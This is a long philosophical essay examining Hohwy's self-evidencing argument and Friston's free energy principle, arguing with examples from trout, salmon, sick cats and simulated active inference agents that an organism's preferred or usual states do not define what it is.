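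The circle is vicious if she uses the conclusion to support the evidence it came from. She might reason that since there probably was a burglar, the footprint was to be expected, and then count it as evidence for the burglar a second time. Her confidence would rise from 50 to 99 per cent without any new evidence. Hempel and Lipton worried about a less obvious case, in which someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint to frighten her. She can't rule out hoaxers by saying that a burglar explains the footprint well, because hoaxers explain it equally well. Nor could she use the burglar to answer a neighbour who thought the print was only a shadow. She needs independent evidence, such as a forced lock or a closer look at the snow.

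Hempel also noticed that all explanations are self-evidencing to some degree. The label therefore doesn't identify a special class of explanations, and we learn little about a brain by calling it self-evidencing until we know what the evidence is for.

### From a hypothesis to an agent

Hohwy assumes a strong version of predictive processing, in which the brain does nothing except reduce errors in its predictions. As in the footprint example, the brain's hypotheses explain its sensory input, and the input supports those hypotheses. The hypotheses come from the brain's generative model, and each success also adds to the evidence for that model. Hohwy follows Friston in treating the model as the agent. Sensory input is then evidence for the agent's existence, because the agent "would not exist unless the sensory input it explains away occurred".

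The agent can seek out this evidence. A brain directs the eyes towards what it expects to see, just as a householder who already suspects a burglar may go to the window to look for footprints. Hohwy writes that the better the brain is at finding input it can explain, the more evidence it gets for its own existence.

The word "indispensable" means something different in Hohwy's version than in Hempel's. In Hempel's pattern, the footprint is indispensable to the householder's belief in the burglar, but the burglar would have existed even if the snow had melted. Hohwy makes the input indispensable to the agent's existence, and nothing in the logic of explanation supports that.

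Sensory input can be evidence that a model is true, it can be evidence that an agent exists, and it can come from the conditions that keep the agent in existence. These three relations are easy to confuse.

The mathematics of free energy concerns evidence for a model. An outcome supports a model when the model made that outcome more probable than its rivals did. If a nurse's thermometer reads 37°C in a cold mortuary, the reading is strong evidence that the patient is alive, since a corpse there would be at about 4°C. In a room heated to 37°C, a corpse would eventually give the same reading, so the nurse couldn't use it to tell whether the patient was alive.

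Evidence that one exists is much easier to get. Descartes thought that being deceived was enough to prove it. The scalding shower is a very improbable input, but the person under it has no doubt that she exists. An agent that only wanted proof of its existence would have no reason to change the water temperature.

An agent needs things such as oxygen, food and warmth to stay in existence, and it can lose them while its sensory input stays unremarkable. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and people who breathe it in a closed garage may notice little more than drowsiness before they lose consciousness. Conversely, an emergency injection may be a painful surprise but save the patient's life.

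The claim that preferences define what an organism is requires that satisfying them help cause the organism to keep existing. If satisfying a preference only provided evidence about an animal, then an animal that failed to satisfy it would have less evidence in its favor, but it would not be dead. The argument provides only evidence for a model, and equating the model with the agent is supposed to turn this evidential relation into a causal one.

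In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, a later essay, Hohwy calls this equation "still somewhat challenging" and suggests that it may need support from an account of self-organisation. He argues that, on the free energy principle, the model itself acts, represents and persists, and nothing else adjusts it. If the Markov blanket that separates an agent from its surroundings breaks down, the model is destroyed, the evidence for it ceases and the agent disappears. This is true, but the loss of evidence is an effect of the breakdown and doesn't explain why the agent disappears.

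A brain in a vat separates evidence from sustenance more clearly. Hohwy imagines a scientist who keeps a brain alive and feeds it signals through its sensory nerves. The brain predicts and explains these signals, which makes them evidence for its own existence, even though everything it infers about its surroundings is false. The enactivists Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson objected that keeping such a brain going would take something very like a living body in a suitable environment. Hohwy finds the point compelling as a remark about brains, but replies that the scientist's main task is still to maintain the activity at the sensory boundary. Yet the scientist must also supply oxygen and glucose. The brain would have a great deal of prediction error but go on living, at least for a while, if the signals became random noise, whereas it would die within minutes if the glucose stopped, even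 if the signals stayed perfectly predictable.

The example also shows how much Hohwy's agent differs from an ordinary animal. In 2016 he mainly argued that a boundary of sensory evidence secludes the mind from the world, and he drew that boundary around the nervous system. Muscles, heart rate and digestion lie outside it, so the brain has to infer their states. On this view, a body temperature of 37°C is a probable cause of signals the agent expects to receive, not a state of the agent. Because a vat could supply those signals, an agent defined this way does not need a warm body to get the evidence it expects.

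If we draw the boundary to exclude the lowest layer of the brain's sensory hierarchy, the remaining layers still predict and explain their input, so they qualify as a smaller self-evidencing agent inside the larger one. Hohwy accepts that each of us may contain many such nested agents. He proposes ranking them by how well they keep returning over the long run to a limited, but not too small, set of states, and thinks the nervous system of a whole organism would probably rank first. That choice is reasonable for explaining behaviour, but if a model defines what an agent is, and one human being contains many models, we need some prior idea of the organism to know whose preferences we mean.

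On a more modest reading of "would not exist unless", this particular model would not exist without its particular history, because sensory input shapes a model's parameters as it learns. That is plausible, but it implies too much, since the householder who sees the footprint would become a new agent just by learning something from it.

Hohwy's argument is strongest with an added premise from biology, that the input an animal expects usually comes from conditions that keep it alive. This is roughly true of warmth and food. Natural selection would be the obvious explanation, but Hohwy does not want his argument to depend on selection.

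### What it is to exist

In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy writes that a system's model defines what kind of system it is and, "in some sense", who it is. He says self-evidencing follows from what it means for a self-organising system to exist at all, and denies that it is a function that some creatures evolved. His 2026 book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, again begins with an analysis of existence.

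Hohwy gave the argument its fullest form in 2021, when he read the free energy principle as conceptual analysis backed by mathematics. We can work out what it is to be a bachelor without surveying bachelors, and Hohwy thinks we can likewise work out what it is for a self-organising system to exist. On his analysis, to exist is to keep returning to a few of one's possible states, which requires action when the surroundings change. The rest of Friston's argument, from low surprisal to free energy, then follows from the concept and the mathematics, without observing organisms.

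This reading changes what could count against the free energy principle. Hohwy compares it to Hamilton's principle in mechanics, which says that a system moves along a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary. On his view, a system that did otherwise would show where Hamilton's principle does not apply, not that it is false. Experiments can refute a theory such as predictive coding because it adds assumptions about real brains, such as that they represent probabilities as bell curves. Critics of the free energy principle must instead find fault with the mathematics or with the concept of existence.

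The concept of existence is the easier part of Hohwy's argument to challenge. Maturana and Varela's autopoiesis offers a rival account, in which a living system exists as long as it produces itself, whichever states it visits. Hohwy acknowledges that there may be other concepts of existence for organisms. Analysis can show what follows from his concept, but not that a biologist should apply it to a trout.

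### How a system could be wrong by its own standard

Hohwy wanted the analysis to solve an old puzzle about mistakes. Suppose an animal has always had a certain inner response to dogs, and one evening it has the same response to a sheep. We would naturally say that it has mistaken the sheep for a dog, but the response may always have meant "dog or sheep", and this may be the first sheep the animal has met. Its past behaviour fits both interpretations. Preferences raise the same problem. If an animal that usually keeps its heart rate low lets it climb one afternoon, it may have failed to meet its standard, or its standard may always have allowed for such afternoons.

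Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this puzzle about following rules, and Saul Kripke later turned it into a general scepticism about meaning. Hohwy thinks two obvious remedies fail. A teacher could show the animal labelled examples of dogs, but the animal would have to interpret the labels too, since they are also sensations, and the standard of correctness would be the teacher's. An engineer could wire the right responses into the animal, but wiring determines only what the animal would do. If it made the animal respond "dog" to a sheep at dusk, nothing in the wiring would make that response wrong. Neither remedy provides a difference between what the animal would do and what it should do.

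A version of the same problem arises in statistics, where one can present any observed pattern of decisions as optimal by choosing suitable prior beliefs. An apparent mistake may therefore reflect only an unusual prior.

Hohwy takes Bayes' rule as the standard for what a system should infer. The rule determines how much weight to give new evidence and how much to give prior belief, and a system that overweights either errs. An organism can rarely do the exact calculation, but it can approach the correct answer, without knowing that answer, by adjusting its guess to lower free energy.

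One could object that "minimise free energy" is itself a rule, so the same puzzle arises for it. Hohwy replies that following this rule is the same thing as existing. A system does not consult the rule and then apply it well or badly, nor does it minimise surprisal as a means to survival. Wittgenstein wrote that when he runs out of justifications for following a rule, he is inclined to say that this is simply what he does. Hohwy takes existence to be the point where justifications run out. What a system would do and what it should do both rest on its existence, so it needs no outside supervisor. Hohwy calls this self-supervision, but he leaves open whether artificial systems running the same algorithms would have norms of their own.

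### Failing and continuing to exist

This solution seems to make mistakes impossible, because if existing is the same as meeting the standard, nothing can fall short of it and still exist. Di Paolo added adaptivity to autopoiesis to deal with a similar problem.

Hohwy answers that free energy has to fall only on average and over time, so it can rise for a while, and a system can be far from the right answer on a given occasion. In the earlier example, an animal that feels heat should put the chance of a hot bath at 90 per cent and of a fever at 10. If it gets these the wrong way round, its free energy is 1.76 nats higher than it need be, and that excess measures its mistake. If it makes this mistake on one occasion in 20 and gets the others exactly right, its average excess is only 0.09 nats, and it clearly still exists despite having been wrong. It can also discover, without anyone telling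 it the answer, that a different guess would lower its free energy, which is an advantage of Hohwy's account.

But the answer requires a period over which to take the average, and Hohwy says only that it should suit the organism. Some errors last a lifetime, as when a hare treats every rustle as a fox. The hare is nearly always wrong and may live longer for it. We can explain away its errors by saying that it has a strong prior expectation of foxes and reasons correctly from it, and the statisticians' result suggests that such an explanation is always available. To call the hare mistaken, we must specify its model independently of how it behaves. But Hohwy says that the states a system tends to visit define its model. If so, an animal that goes wrong often enough changes what is normal for it, and therefore the standard for judging whether it has gone wrong.

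Averages can also hide the most serious mistakes. Suppose a woman of 80 spends an hour at a body temperature so low that its surprisal is 5.30 nats. Spread over the roughly 700,000 hours of her life, that hour adds about eight millionths of a nat to her average. Her average at the end of the hour is the same whether she then recovers, which would make the hour a brief lapse of the kind Hohwy's answer permits, or dies. Including the hours after her death would raise the average, but then we would be using her death to explain what was wrong with being cold.

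Hohwy's standard also falls short of the claim about preferences, because Bayes' rule is a standard only for beliefs. A walker lost in a snowstorm may infer with perfect accuracy that her temperature has fallen to 33°C. The gap between her guess and the exact answer is then zero, so her inference satisfies Bayes' rule. The danger she is in appears in the other part of free energy, the surprisal, which is high only because her model gives a high probability to 37°C.

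Hohwy extends his account to action. An agent can rank possible actions, such as putting on a coat or leaving it off, by how close each would bring it to the states it expects to occupy. Putting the coat on ranks higher because it leads to a more expected temperature. The expected states supply the standard for choosing between actions, but the argument takes those states as given. If the agent expected 33°C, the same procedure would favor taking the coat off. Hohwy's account may explain how an organism can misjudge its situation or choose a poor way of reaching its goals, but it doesn't explain why one set of goals belongs to the organism and another would not.

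### Williams and the limits of a priori argument

Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, objects to drawing conclusions about real mechanisms from premises like Hohwy's. He distinguishes two claims that are both called the free energy principle. On the descriptive reading, we can redescribe any self-organising system as if it minimised free energy. On the explanatory reading, such systems stay in existence through mechanisms that minimise it using probabilistic models and approximate Bayesian inference. Reflection on what it is to exist may establish the descriptive claim, but only the explanatory one would explain how a brain works. Williams argues that the principle seems both certain and informative because its defenders switch between the two readings.

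His counterexamples are machines that people know how to build, such as James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with a pair of weighted arms on a spindle. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, and when it slows down, they drop and let more through. The governor holds the engine near its usual state, and we can describe it in terms of surprisal. Yet we can also fully describe its parts and what they do without mentioning a probability distribution. Economists likewise describe people as if they maximised expected utility, and biologists describe organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, without supposing that either does the calculation.

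A reviewer of Williams's paper replied that mathematical arguments often explain things in biology. Ronald Fisher showed why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. If females are scarce, the average female leaves more offspring than the average male, so parents who produce daughters have more grandchildren, and the numbers even out. The argument works whatever mechanism determines sex. Williams answers that it still depends on a fact about the world, that natural selection favours reproductive strategies that leave more descendants. The argument from existence has no such premise. He quotes Hohwy's statement that the aim is "to analyse existence in terms of surprise minimization" rather than to explain one by the other.

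Hohwy had already conceded much of this. He denied that the principle entails any particular design for the brain, and proposed that it should guide the construction of theories that experiments can test. Williams thinks the principle then gives us no reason to accept those theories. If the evidence shows that part of the brain performs approximate Bayesian inference, we should believe it because of that evidence, and being able to redescribe every self-organising system in the same terms adds no support. He does not object to using the mathematics to build models, and he accepts that the models have been fruitful.

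This seems right as a criticism of the inference from existence to brain mechanisms. It is less decisive against Hohwy's 2021 argument, which gives a different reason to prefer theories that conform to the principle, namely that they allow for a system to be mistaken. But Williams's distinction is a problem for that argument too. Suppose a Watt governor sticks and the engine races. If being describable as an approximate Bayesian is enough to give a system its own standard, then the governor has misjudged the engine's speed by its own standard, which is hard to believe. Hohwy would probably exclude the governor, since he suggests that devices whose actions a designer has fixed in advance are not self-organising in the relevant sense. But if having a standard depends on a certain kind of internal organisation, only investigation can show which systems have one.

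The same holds for preferences. The descriptive reading lets us assign a prior preference for 37°C to anyone whose body temperature stays close to it. Physiologists would have to determine whether the human nervous system contains an expectation of 37°C and defends that temperature because of it.

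## 2015 to 2022: Preferences as the part of a model that says what kind of thing it is

Variational free energy measures how well an agent's guess fits what it is sensing now. But someone deciding whether to take a coat has to compare sensations she might have later, which depend on her decision. From about 2015, Friston and his collaborators used a second quantity, expected free energy, to rank courses of action by their probable outcomes. In active inference, the theory of perception, action and planning that uses both quantities, the states an animal expects to occupy serve as goals for planning. Several writers on the theory have since said that these goals define the animal.

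### Risk and ambiguity

A policy, written π, is a sequence of possible actions, such as walking to the kitchen and opening the fridge. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, give a form of expected free energy that shows where preferences come in. For a single future moment it is

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

The first term is the risk. Q(o | π) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it follows policy π, and P(o | C) is the probability of that outcome under its preferences, C. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln Q(o | π) − ln P(o | C) over the outcomes the agent predicts. Risk is zero if the predicted and preferred distributions are identical, and it grows as they differ more.

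The second term is the ambiguity. Q(s | π) is the probability that the policy leads to hidden state s, P(o | s) is the probability of each outcome in that state, and H is entropy. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it is ambiguous, because even someone who knew the person's weight could not predict the reading. An agent that keeps ambiguity low will look for a better scale. The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to e^(−G), sometimes multiplying G by a constant that sets how decisive the choice is.

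Sajid and colleagues repeat an argument by contradiction for why an agent should favour policies with low expected free energy. An agent that minimises free energy makes its own expectations come true. If it expected to choose policies with high expected free energy, it would choose them, and so would not minimise free energy. Sajid and colleagues concede that this leaves open which formula to use for the future. Beren Millidge and others had proposed one that leaves out ambiguity, but the agents it describes do not seek information, and Sajid and colleagues wanted to model curious agents. So even if everything that persists must minimise free energy, their choice of formula for planning partly reflects a judgement about how animals behave.

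The logarithm of an outcome's preferred probability works as a measure of its value, so one can rewrite a reward function, the score that an ordinary learning program tries to maximise, as a set of prior preferences, or the reverse. The one real difference, according to Sajid and colleagues, is that a program that maximises reward tries to get the best outcome all the time, whereas an agent that keeps its risk low tries to get each outcome about as often as its preferences specify.

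### Reading preferences off a steady state

This leaves open where P(o | C) comes from. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, equates an agent's preferences with the distribution of its states at nonequilibrium steady state. He considers a bounded system, which he calls a particle whatever its size, that starts in a known state. At first we can predict its states fairly well from that starting state, but the starting state matters less over time, and the prediction settles into the steady-state distribution. From then on, Friston argues, expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of the particle's later states. Such a particle will look as if it were choosing actions to keep expected free energy low, with the steady-state distribution as its preferences.

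Friston thinks we can read that distribution in two ways. Statistically, it is a generative model that explains the particle's sensations, and in planning, it describes the states the particle "aspires to". He writes of "a priori preferred (i.e., nonequilibrium steady-state) states" as if the two descriptions were interchangeable.

Preferences of this kind clearly belong to a thing in one sense. The steady-state distribution summarises how the system moves, so it can't be changed without changing something else about the system. But a thermostat in a room also has a steady-state distribution, and turning the dial changes that distribution without making a different thermostat. The distribution evidently includes some facts about a thing that are not part of what it is, and Friston's identification gives us no way to tell which facts those are.

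Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) apply the idea to organisms in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, where they hold that the states an organism keeps returning to are "constitutive of that agent's phenotype". But by "phenotype" they mean a description of the states in which we typically observe the organism. On that definition the claim could hardly be false, and it leaves open whether the organism needs those states. They say separately that states outside the usual range are incompatible with the system's long-term existence, as being on dry land is for a fish.

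In their textbook *Active Inference*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022) build the premise into their definition of surprise, which measures how far an agent's sensations differ from its preferred ones, "that is, those that preserve its integrity". Their example is also a fish, which prefers being in the water. The definition treats what the fish prefers and what keeps it alive as the same thing. This is usually true of a fish's preference for water, but a trout that takes an angler's fly is acting on a preference that may kill it.

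The most explicit statement about identity is in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on designing artificial intelligence. It proposes that an agent should label each outcome by how likely it is that "this would happen to me". The agent's preferences are then constraints that define the "kind of thing I am". *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same words but reverses the relation, so that an agent's set points depend on the outcomes it expects to bring about given "the kind of thing that it is".

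If an organism's kind determines its preferences, we could identify a trout by dissecting it and then work out what it ought to prefer. If its preferences determine its kind, we would have to know what it prefers first, and a trout that preferred dry land would count as some other kind of creature rather than a trout whose preferences endanger it. Albarracin and colleagues also write that, in practice, the experimenter building such an agent either chooses the numbers that encode its preferences or fits them to data.

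### Swapping an animal's preferences

Suppose an animal can sense exactly how much energy it has, so that ambiguity is zero and only risk affects what it does. Its energy is either low or normal, and its preferences give these outcomes probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. It can forage or rest. If it forages, it predicts low energy with a probability of 0.2 and normal energy with a probability of 0.8. The risk of foraging is then

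0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.95) = 0.14 nats

The table gives the risk of both policies, first with these preferences and then with the two preferred probabilities swapped.

| Policy | Predicted low energy | Predicted normal energy | Risk (nats) | Risk after the swap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 1.91 |
| Rest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.56 |

With the original preferences, foraging has the lower risk, so the animal forages. After the swap, resting has the lower risk, so the animal rests and eventually starves.

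The equations work equally well for both animals. The second predicts the results of foraging as accurately as the first and compares its options in the same way. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) attributes odd behaviour in such agents to "mis-specified beliefs, unusual preferences, or incorrect model assumptions" rather than to the decision mechanism. The second animal's preferences are unusual, but we would need some standard besides the formula to call them mistaken.

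Even the original preferences are a little strange as a description of what an animal needs. A policy that guaranteed normal energy would have a risk of 0.05, while one that left the animal short of energy a twentieth of the time would have a risk of zero, so the animal would slightly prefer to go hungry now and then. Giving low energy a probability of 0.05 makes sense as a record of how often animals like it run low, but no animal needs to run low.

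Sajid and colleagues carried out something close to the swap, with the agent's preferences changing through experience. Their agent moved around a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. An episode ended when the agent reached either of them, or after 15 moves. At first they gave it a preference of 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, so that it expected the Frisbee about 3,000 times as strongly as the hole. It scored an average of 99.9 out of 100 when the Frisbee stayed in one place, and 98.9 when the Frisbee and the hole changed places several times. An agent with no preferences scored about 50, because it fell in the hole as often as it found the Frisbee.

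Sajid and colleagues then removed the preferences and let the agent learn new ones by counting the outcomes it met, so it came to prefer whatever happened to it often. Some agents kept ending up with the Frisbee and came to seek it, while others kept falling in the hole and came to seek that. In another run, the agent learned its preferences while also learning about the lake. It explored for a few episodes and then went straight to the hole. They write that it had learned "that this is the kind of creature it is".

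Sajid and colleagues count the hole-seekers as successful because they take an agent's ultimate goal to be maintaining a coherent phenotype and persisting over time. But the hole did the agent no harm, since the program put it back on the starting square after each episode, and it persisted whatever it preferred. A person who fell through the ice on a real lake would be unlikely to survive enough falls to learn to prefer them. Sajid and colleagues also suggest that outcomes an agent can achieve support its viability because it can achieve them. This can't be right in general, since drowning is achievable too. The agent learned a stable pattern of behaviour, and "the kind of creature it is" here means only what it usually does.

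Most modellers do not let agents learn their preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that the modeller generally has to specify the preference distribution in advance, and that the literature has hardly discussed how to do it. They compared four ways of setting it for agents that had to cross a three-by-three grid in four moves. Some agents had a "hard" goal, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a "soft" goal, with the probability spread over several squares. Half of the agents of each type also had an intermediate goal for every step. All ten agents with hard and intermediate goals reached the corner every time from the eighth episode onwards, but they learned less about the rest of the grid than agents without intermediate goals. The comparison is useful to engineers, but it makes sense only because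 they can choose an agent's preferences.

### What natural selection adds

A defender of the constitutive claim would say the swap proves very little. We can model an animal that prefers low energy, but we won't find one, because it would starve. The animals that exist are those whose preferences match what keeps them alive.

This reply is probably the correct explanation of why animals seek food, but it depends on facts that are not in the formula. Suppose any animal with low energy has a 10 per cent chance of dying that day. The foragers in the example then have a 2 per cent chance of dying each day, and the resters 6 per cent. If we start with 1,000 of each, about 133 foragers and 2 resters will be left after 100 days. If low energy were harmless and nothing else killed them, all 2,000 would still be alive. If normal energy were the dangerous condition, perhaps because well-fed animals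 attracted a parasite, the resters would last longer. The risks in the table are the same in all three cases. Which preferences are good for the animal depends on the death rate, which is not part of either risk or ambiguity.

Friston might reply that his steady-state distribution already takes death into account. An animal that starves does not stay in a steady state of low energy, so on his view the swapped distribution never described a real animal's steady state. This reply protects the identification, but it also means that when someone builds an agent and gives it a preference distribution, as Torresan and colleagues did, those numbers are not preferences in his sense unless the agent would settle into that distribution. Whether it would depends on its body and surroundings, which again are outside the formula for choosing actions.

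A further difficulty with the reply is that the animal with swapped preferences exists for some days before it starves. During that time it is presumably a member of its species with something badly wrong with it. Selection explains why such animals are rare, as it explains why few animals are born without a working heart. This doesn't imply that an animal with the wrong preferences is a different kind of thing.

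It also matters whether survival requires an animal to have a preference or only to have a need met. Damage to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, leaves some people without a sense of thirst. They can live for years by drinking the amount of water their doctors prescribe each day. They need water as much as anyone else, but they lack the inborn expectation that would normally send them to look for it. Other preferences, such as a wish to stay well, can lead them to drink instead. The selection reply shows that somebody or something must keep providing the water. A wild animal nearly always has to find its own, which is why need and preference are so rarely separate in nature.

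Selection does not reliably favour long life, either. In most species of antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, the males mate so intensively during their only breeding season that they all die at the end of it. They inherit this drive just as they inherit hunger. A defender who uses selection to explain which preferences an animal has must accept that some of those preferences help to kill it. This may be a good reason for Hohwy to have left selection out of his argument.

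### Blood sugar, company and chess

A person has thousands of preferences, and active inference represents them all in the same way. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) allows prior preferences to be either psychological or hard-wired by evolution. It seems unlikely that all of a person's preferences define the person.

Blood sugar is the best case for the claim. Bellingrath uses it as his example of a prior preference; he writes that people expect their blood glucose to stay in a beneficial range. The expectation is statistical, since most people don't know their glucose level. Someone whose level falls far enough loses consciousness and may die. People with type 1 diabetes can no longer keep their glucose within safe limits unaided, and stay alive by injecting insulin.

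It is harder to say whether a preference for company defines what an organism is. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston list the goals of simple organisms as nutrients and shelter, and those of more complex ones as friends and jobs, as though these differed only in complexity. The comparison is fair for a newborn baby, who would die without other people. An adult hermit may be lonely and less healthy, but he is alive and no less human. If he grew up sociable and then lost all interest in other people, his sister might say he had become a different person, meaning that his character had changed. To his doctor he would be the same patient, with the same blood group and allergies. "The kind of thing I am" can mean my character or the organism I am, and the argument from survival supports only the second meaning.

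Friston, Ramstead and colleagues try to rank preferences by precision. Some are precise, such as not wanting to be eaten or embarrassed, and others are loose, such as "I prefer coffee in the morning, but tea is nice". If someone expects coffee with a probability of 0.6 and tea with 0.4, her surprisal is only 0.41 nats higher when tea arrives than when coffee does. If she gives public embarrassment a probability of one in a thousand, its surprisal is 6.9 nats. That may be a fair measure of how hard she will try to avoid embarrassment, but it does not measure what embarrassment would do to her. Their own examples show this, because they group being embarrassed with being eaten, although people recover from embarrassment.

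A taste for chess fails the test of survival, because people can give it up without any danger. They learn it much as the agent on the frozen lake learned to like Frisbees, by playing and finding that they go on playing. Active inference may not even count it as a preference about outcomes, since models of this kind usually have a separate term, E, for what an agent tends to do regardless of expected free energy. A man who plays every Thursday because he always has could have a strong habit in E and no preference for chess in C. He might behave the same way at the club if he did have the preference, so an observer who wanted to infer his identity from his preferences would first have to decide whether the chess belongs in C or E.

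## 2016 to 2023: Whether an organism's usual states are the states it needs

An observer can find an organism's characteristic states, the ones it is usually in, by counting how often each occurs. These counts don't show what the organism needs, whether they record how often a man plays chess on Thursdays or what his blood pressure usually is. To find its viable states, in which it can go on living, the observer has to know what happens to the organism after it enters them. Ashby tested viability in this sense by disturbing animals and watching the result.

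The free energy principle deals with characteristic states, the ones a system occupies most often, because a steady-state distribution gives the share of time the system spends in each state. The claim that preferred states define an organism depends on viable states, the ones in which it can survive. How often an organism occupies a state doesn't show whether that state is viable.

Writers in this field often move without comment between the states an organism needs and the states it is usually in. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) starts from the states that are consistent with an organism's existence and concludes that the organism will spend most of its time in a fairly small set of characteristic states. That is reasonable, since an animal can be alive only in states that permit life, but it doesn't follow that its usual states are good for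 it. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) simply associates a creature's phenotypic states with the ones it is in most of the time.

Unusual states are not necessarily dangerous. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, define a "viable bound" as the states within which a system can remain intact, then treat states inside it as probable and states outside it as improbable. But a body temperature of 39.5°C is improbable, and most people can survive it. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, write that a system in uncharacteristic states would be non-existent, in the sense that it would no longer be in the states of that kind of thing, and give the example of a fish out of water. A fish on a boat's deck is in a state that is both unusual and deadly. But when British settlers shipped trout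 eggs to Tasmania and New Zealand in the 1860s, the fish grew up in rivers where no trout had lived before, and they flourished. The neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked in 2012 whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in.

### Illness, spawning and death

Suppose a cat with kidney disease has had high blood pressure for most of its life. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume a 1 per cent risk of death in a month of high pressure and a 0.1 per cent risk in a month of normal pressure.

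| Blood pressure | Share of the cat's readings | Surprisal (nats) | Chance of surviving three years at this pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 0.05 | 70% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 3.00 | 96% |

If the cat's preferences were just its characteristic states, it would prefer the blood pressure that is damaging its eyes and kidneys, and a vet who lowered that pressure would make the cat worse off. Using the readings of healthy cats instead doesn't solve the problem, because we already need to know which pressures are good for a cat to pick out the healthy ones.

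Sockeye salmon pose a different problem, because even healthy ones have a preference that leads to their death. They stop eating on the way to the stream where they hatched, spawn there, and die within weeks. The drive to return is inherited, very strong and typical of the species. Biologists have castrated young kokanee, a landlocked form of the sockeye, and some of the fish lived about twice as long as usual. So a salmon can go on existing without satisfying this preference but dies soon after satisfying it, which is the opposite of what a constitutive preference requires. Dying after spawning may be part of being a salmon, but in that case the preference completes the salmon's life without prolonging it.

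A dead body also has characteristic states. A mammoth that lived for 60 years and then lay in the Siberian permafrost for 30,000 has spent 99.8 per cent of that time frozen, so the most common temperature in its record is that of the carcass. Friston can correctly reply, as in the mortuary example, that the frozen readings are surprising under a model of the living animal. But to choose that model, we must already know which 60 years of the record to use.

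Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) formalized the difficulty in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They wanted to measure how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it to keep existing, so they needed a measure of how well it does so. They chose negative entropy because the set of viable states is usually tiny. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium makes a living *E. coli*. A system whose states are widely spread is very unlikely to be in such a small set, so low entropy is necessary for staying alive.

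Low entropy isn't sufficient for viability, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. In a system with 1,000 possible states, ten of them viable, being equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 gives an entropy of 6.91 nats and a 1 per cent chance of being viable. An animal that spends 95 per cent of its time spread evenly across the ten viable states, and the rest spread evenly across the others, has an entropy of 2.73 nats. A corpse that is equally likely to be in any of ten non-viable states, and is never in any other, has an entropy of only 2.30 nats. Kolchinsky and Wolpert add that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure doesn't show whether something has kept its identity. A person who turned into a rhinoceros might have no higher entropy than before.

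They also consider measuring the probability that a system is in its viable set. This would give the right answer for the corpse, but it requires specifying the set first, which they call an "incredibly challenging" problem even for *E. coli*.

### Trying to close the gap

One response is to restrict the claim to a few essential variables, such as temperature, oxygen and blood pressure, which leaves out preferences for chess or coffee. But blood pressure was the problem in the cat example, so the defender must also replace the cat's usual readings with the limits beyond which it would die. Those limits come from physiology and are not in the steady-state distribution. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, write of a system's "existential variables" and concede that it is generally difficult to specify a full set of them. Limits alone also don't explain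 why the cat should prefer a safe pressure to one just short of fatal, which is the problem that led Di Paolo to add adaptivity to autopoiesis. We could grade pressures by the chance of survival, as in the last column of the table, but that column came from death rates, not the cat's readings.

The states that remain under this restriction do belong to the individual, because this particular cat will die if its blood pressure rises too far. However, keeping its blood pressure down is a need, and the cat may have no corresponding preference, since cats don't seek out blood pressure tablets.

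Averaging over a lineage avoids some of these problems. The right blood pressure for a cat would be the one that was usual among its ancestors, whatever its own has been. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss a similar approach to meaning, called teleosemantics. A frog snaps at small dark spots because in its evolutionary past such spots were often flies, and on this approach that history makes the spots mean food. Biologists reason similarly when they say the heart is for pumping blood.

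The average can't cover every member of the lineage, though. A female sockeye lays a few thousand eggs, and in a stable population about two of them survive to spawn, so most salmon die young. If we count only ancestors, all of them lived long enough to breed, but then natural selection mostly determines which states count as preferred. All of a salmon's ancestors also spawned, and nearly all of them died of it, so the fatal journey upstream counts as preferred. This preference helps to keep salmon in existence but kills the salmon that has it, so it belongs to the individual only as a member of its kind. A spawning salmon is therefore a poor example of the agent Friston and Hohwy described, which gathers evidence for its own existence.

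Kolchinsky and Wolpert also object that it is unclear how to apply an account based on history to the first primitive cells or to organisms that people design. If chemists built a working bacterium from simple ingredients, it would have no ancestors, but it would still starve without sugar.

A defender might instead appeal to the outcomes an organism would avoid if it foresaw them. A cat that knew it was going blind would presumably take its tablets. This fits how active inference handles planning, and it loosens the link between preferences and usual states. Beni and Friston (2024) write in *Carving teleology at its joints* that when a system models the consequences of its actions, its goals are intended future states that it may or may not reach. A woman who has been in pain every day for years can then still have the goal of being free of pain.

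But few organisms can foresee much. Corcoran and colleagues distinguish the flexible behaviour found even in bacteria from the ability to consider what would happen in circumstances other than the present ones. A bacterium that could foresee starvation would be so different from real bacteria that its preferences would tell us little about theirs.

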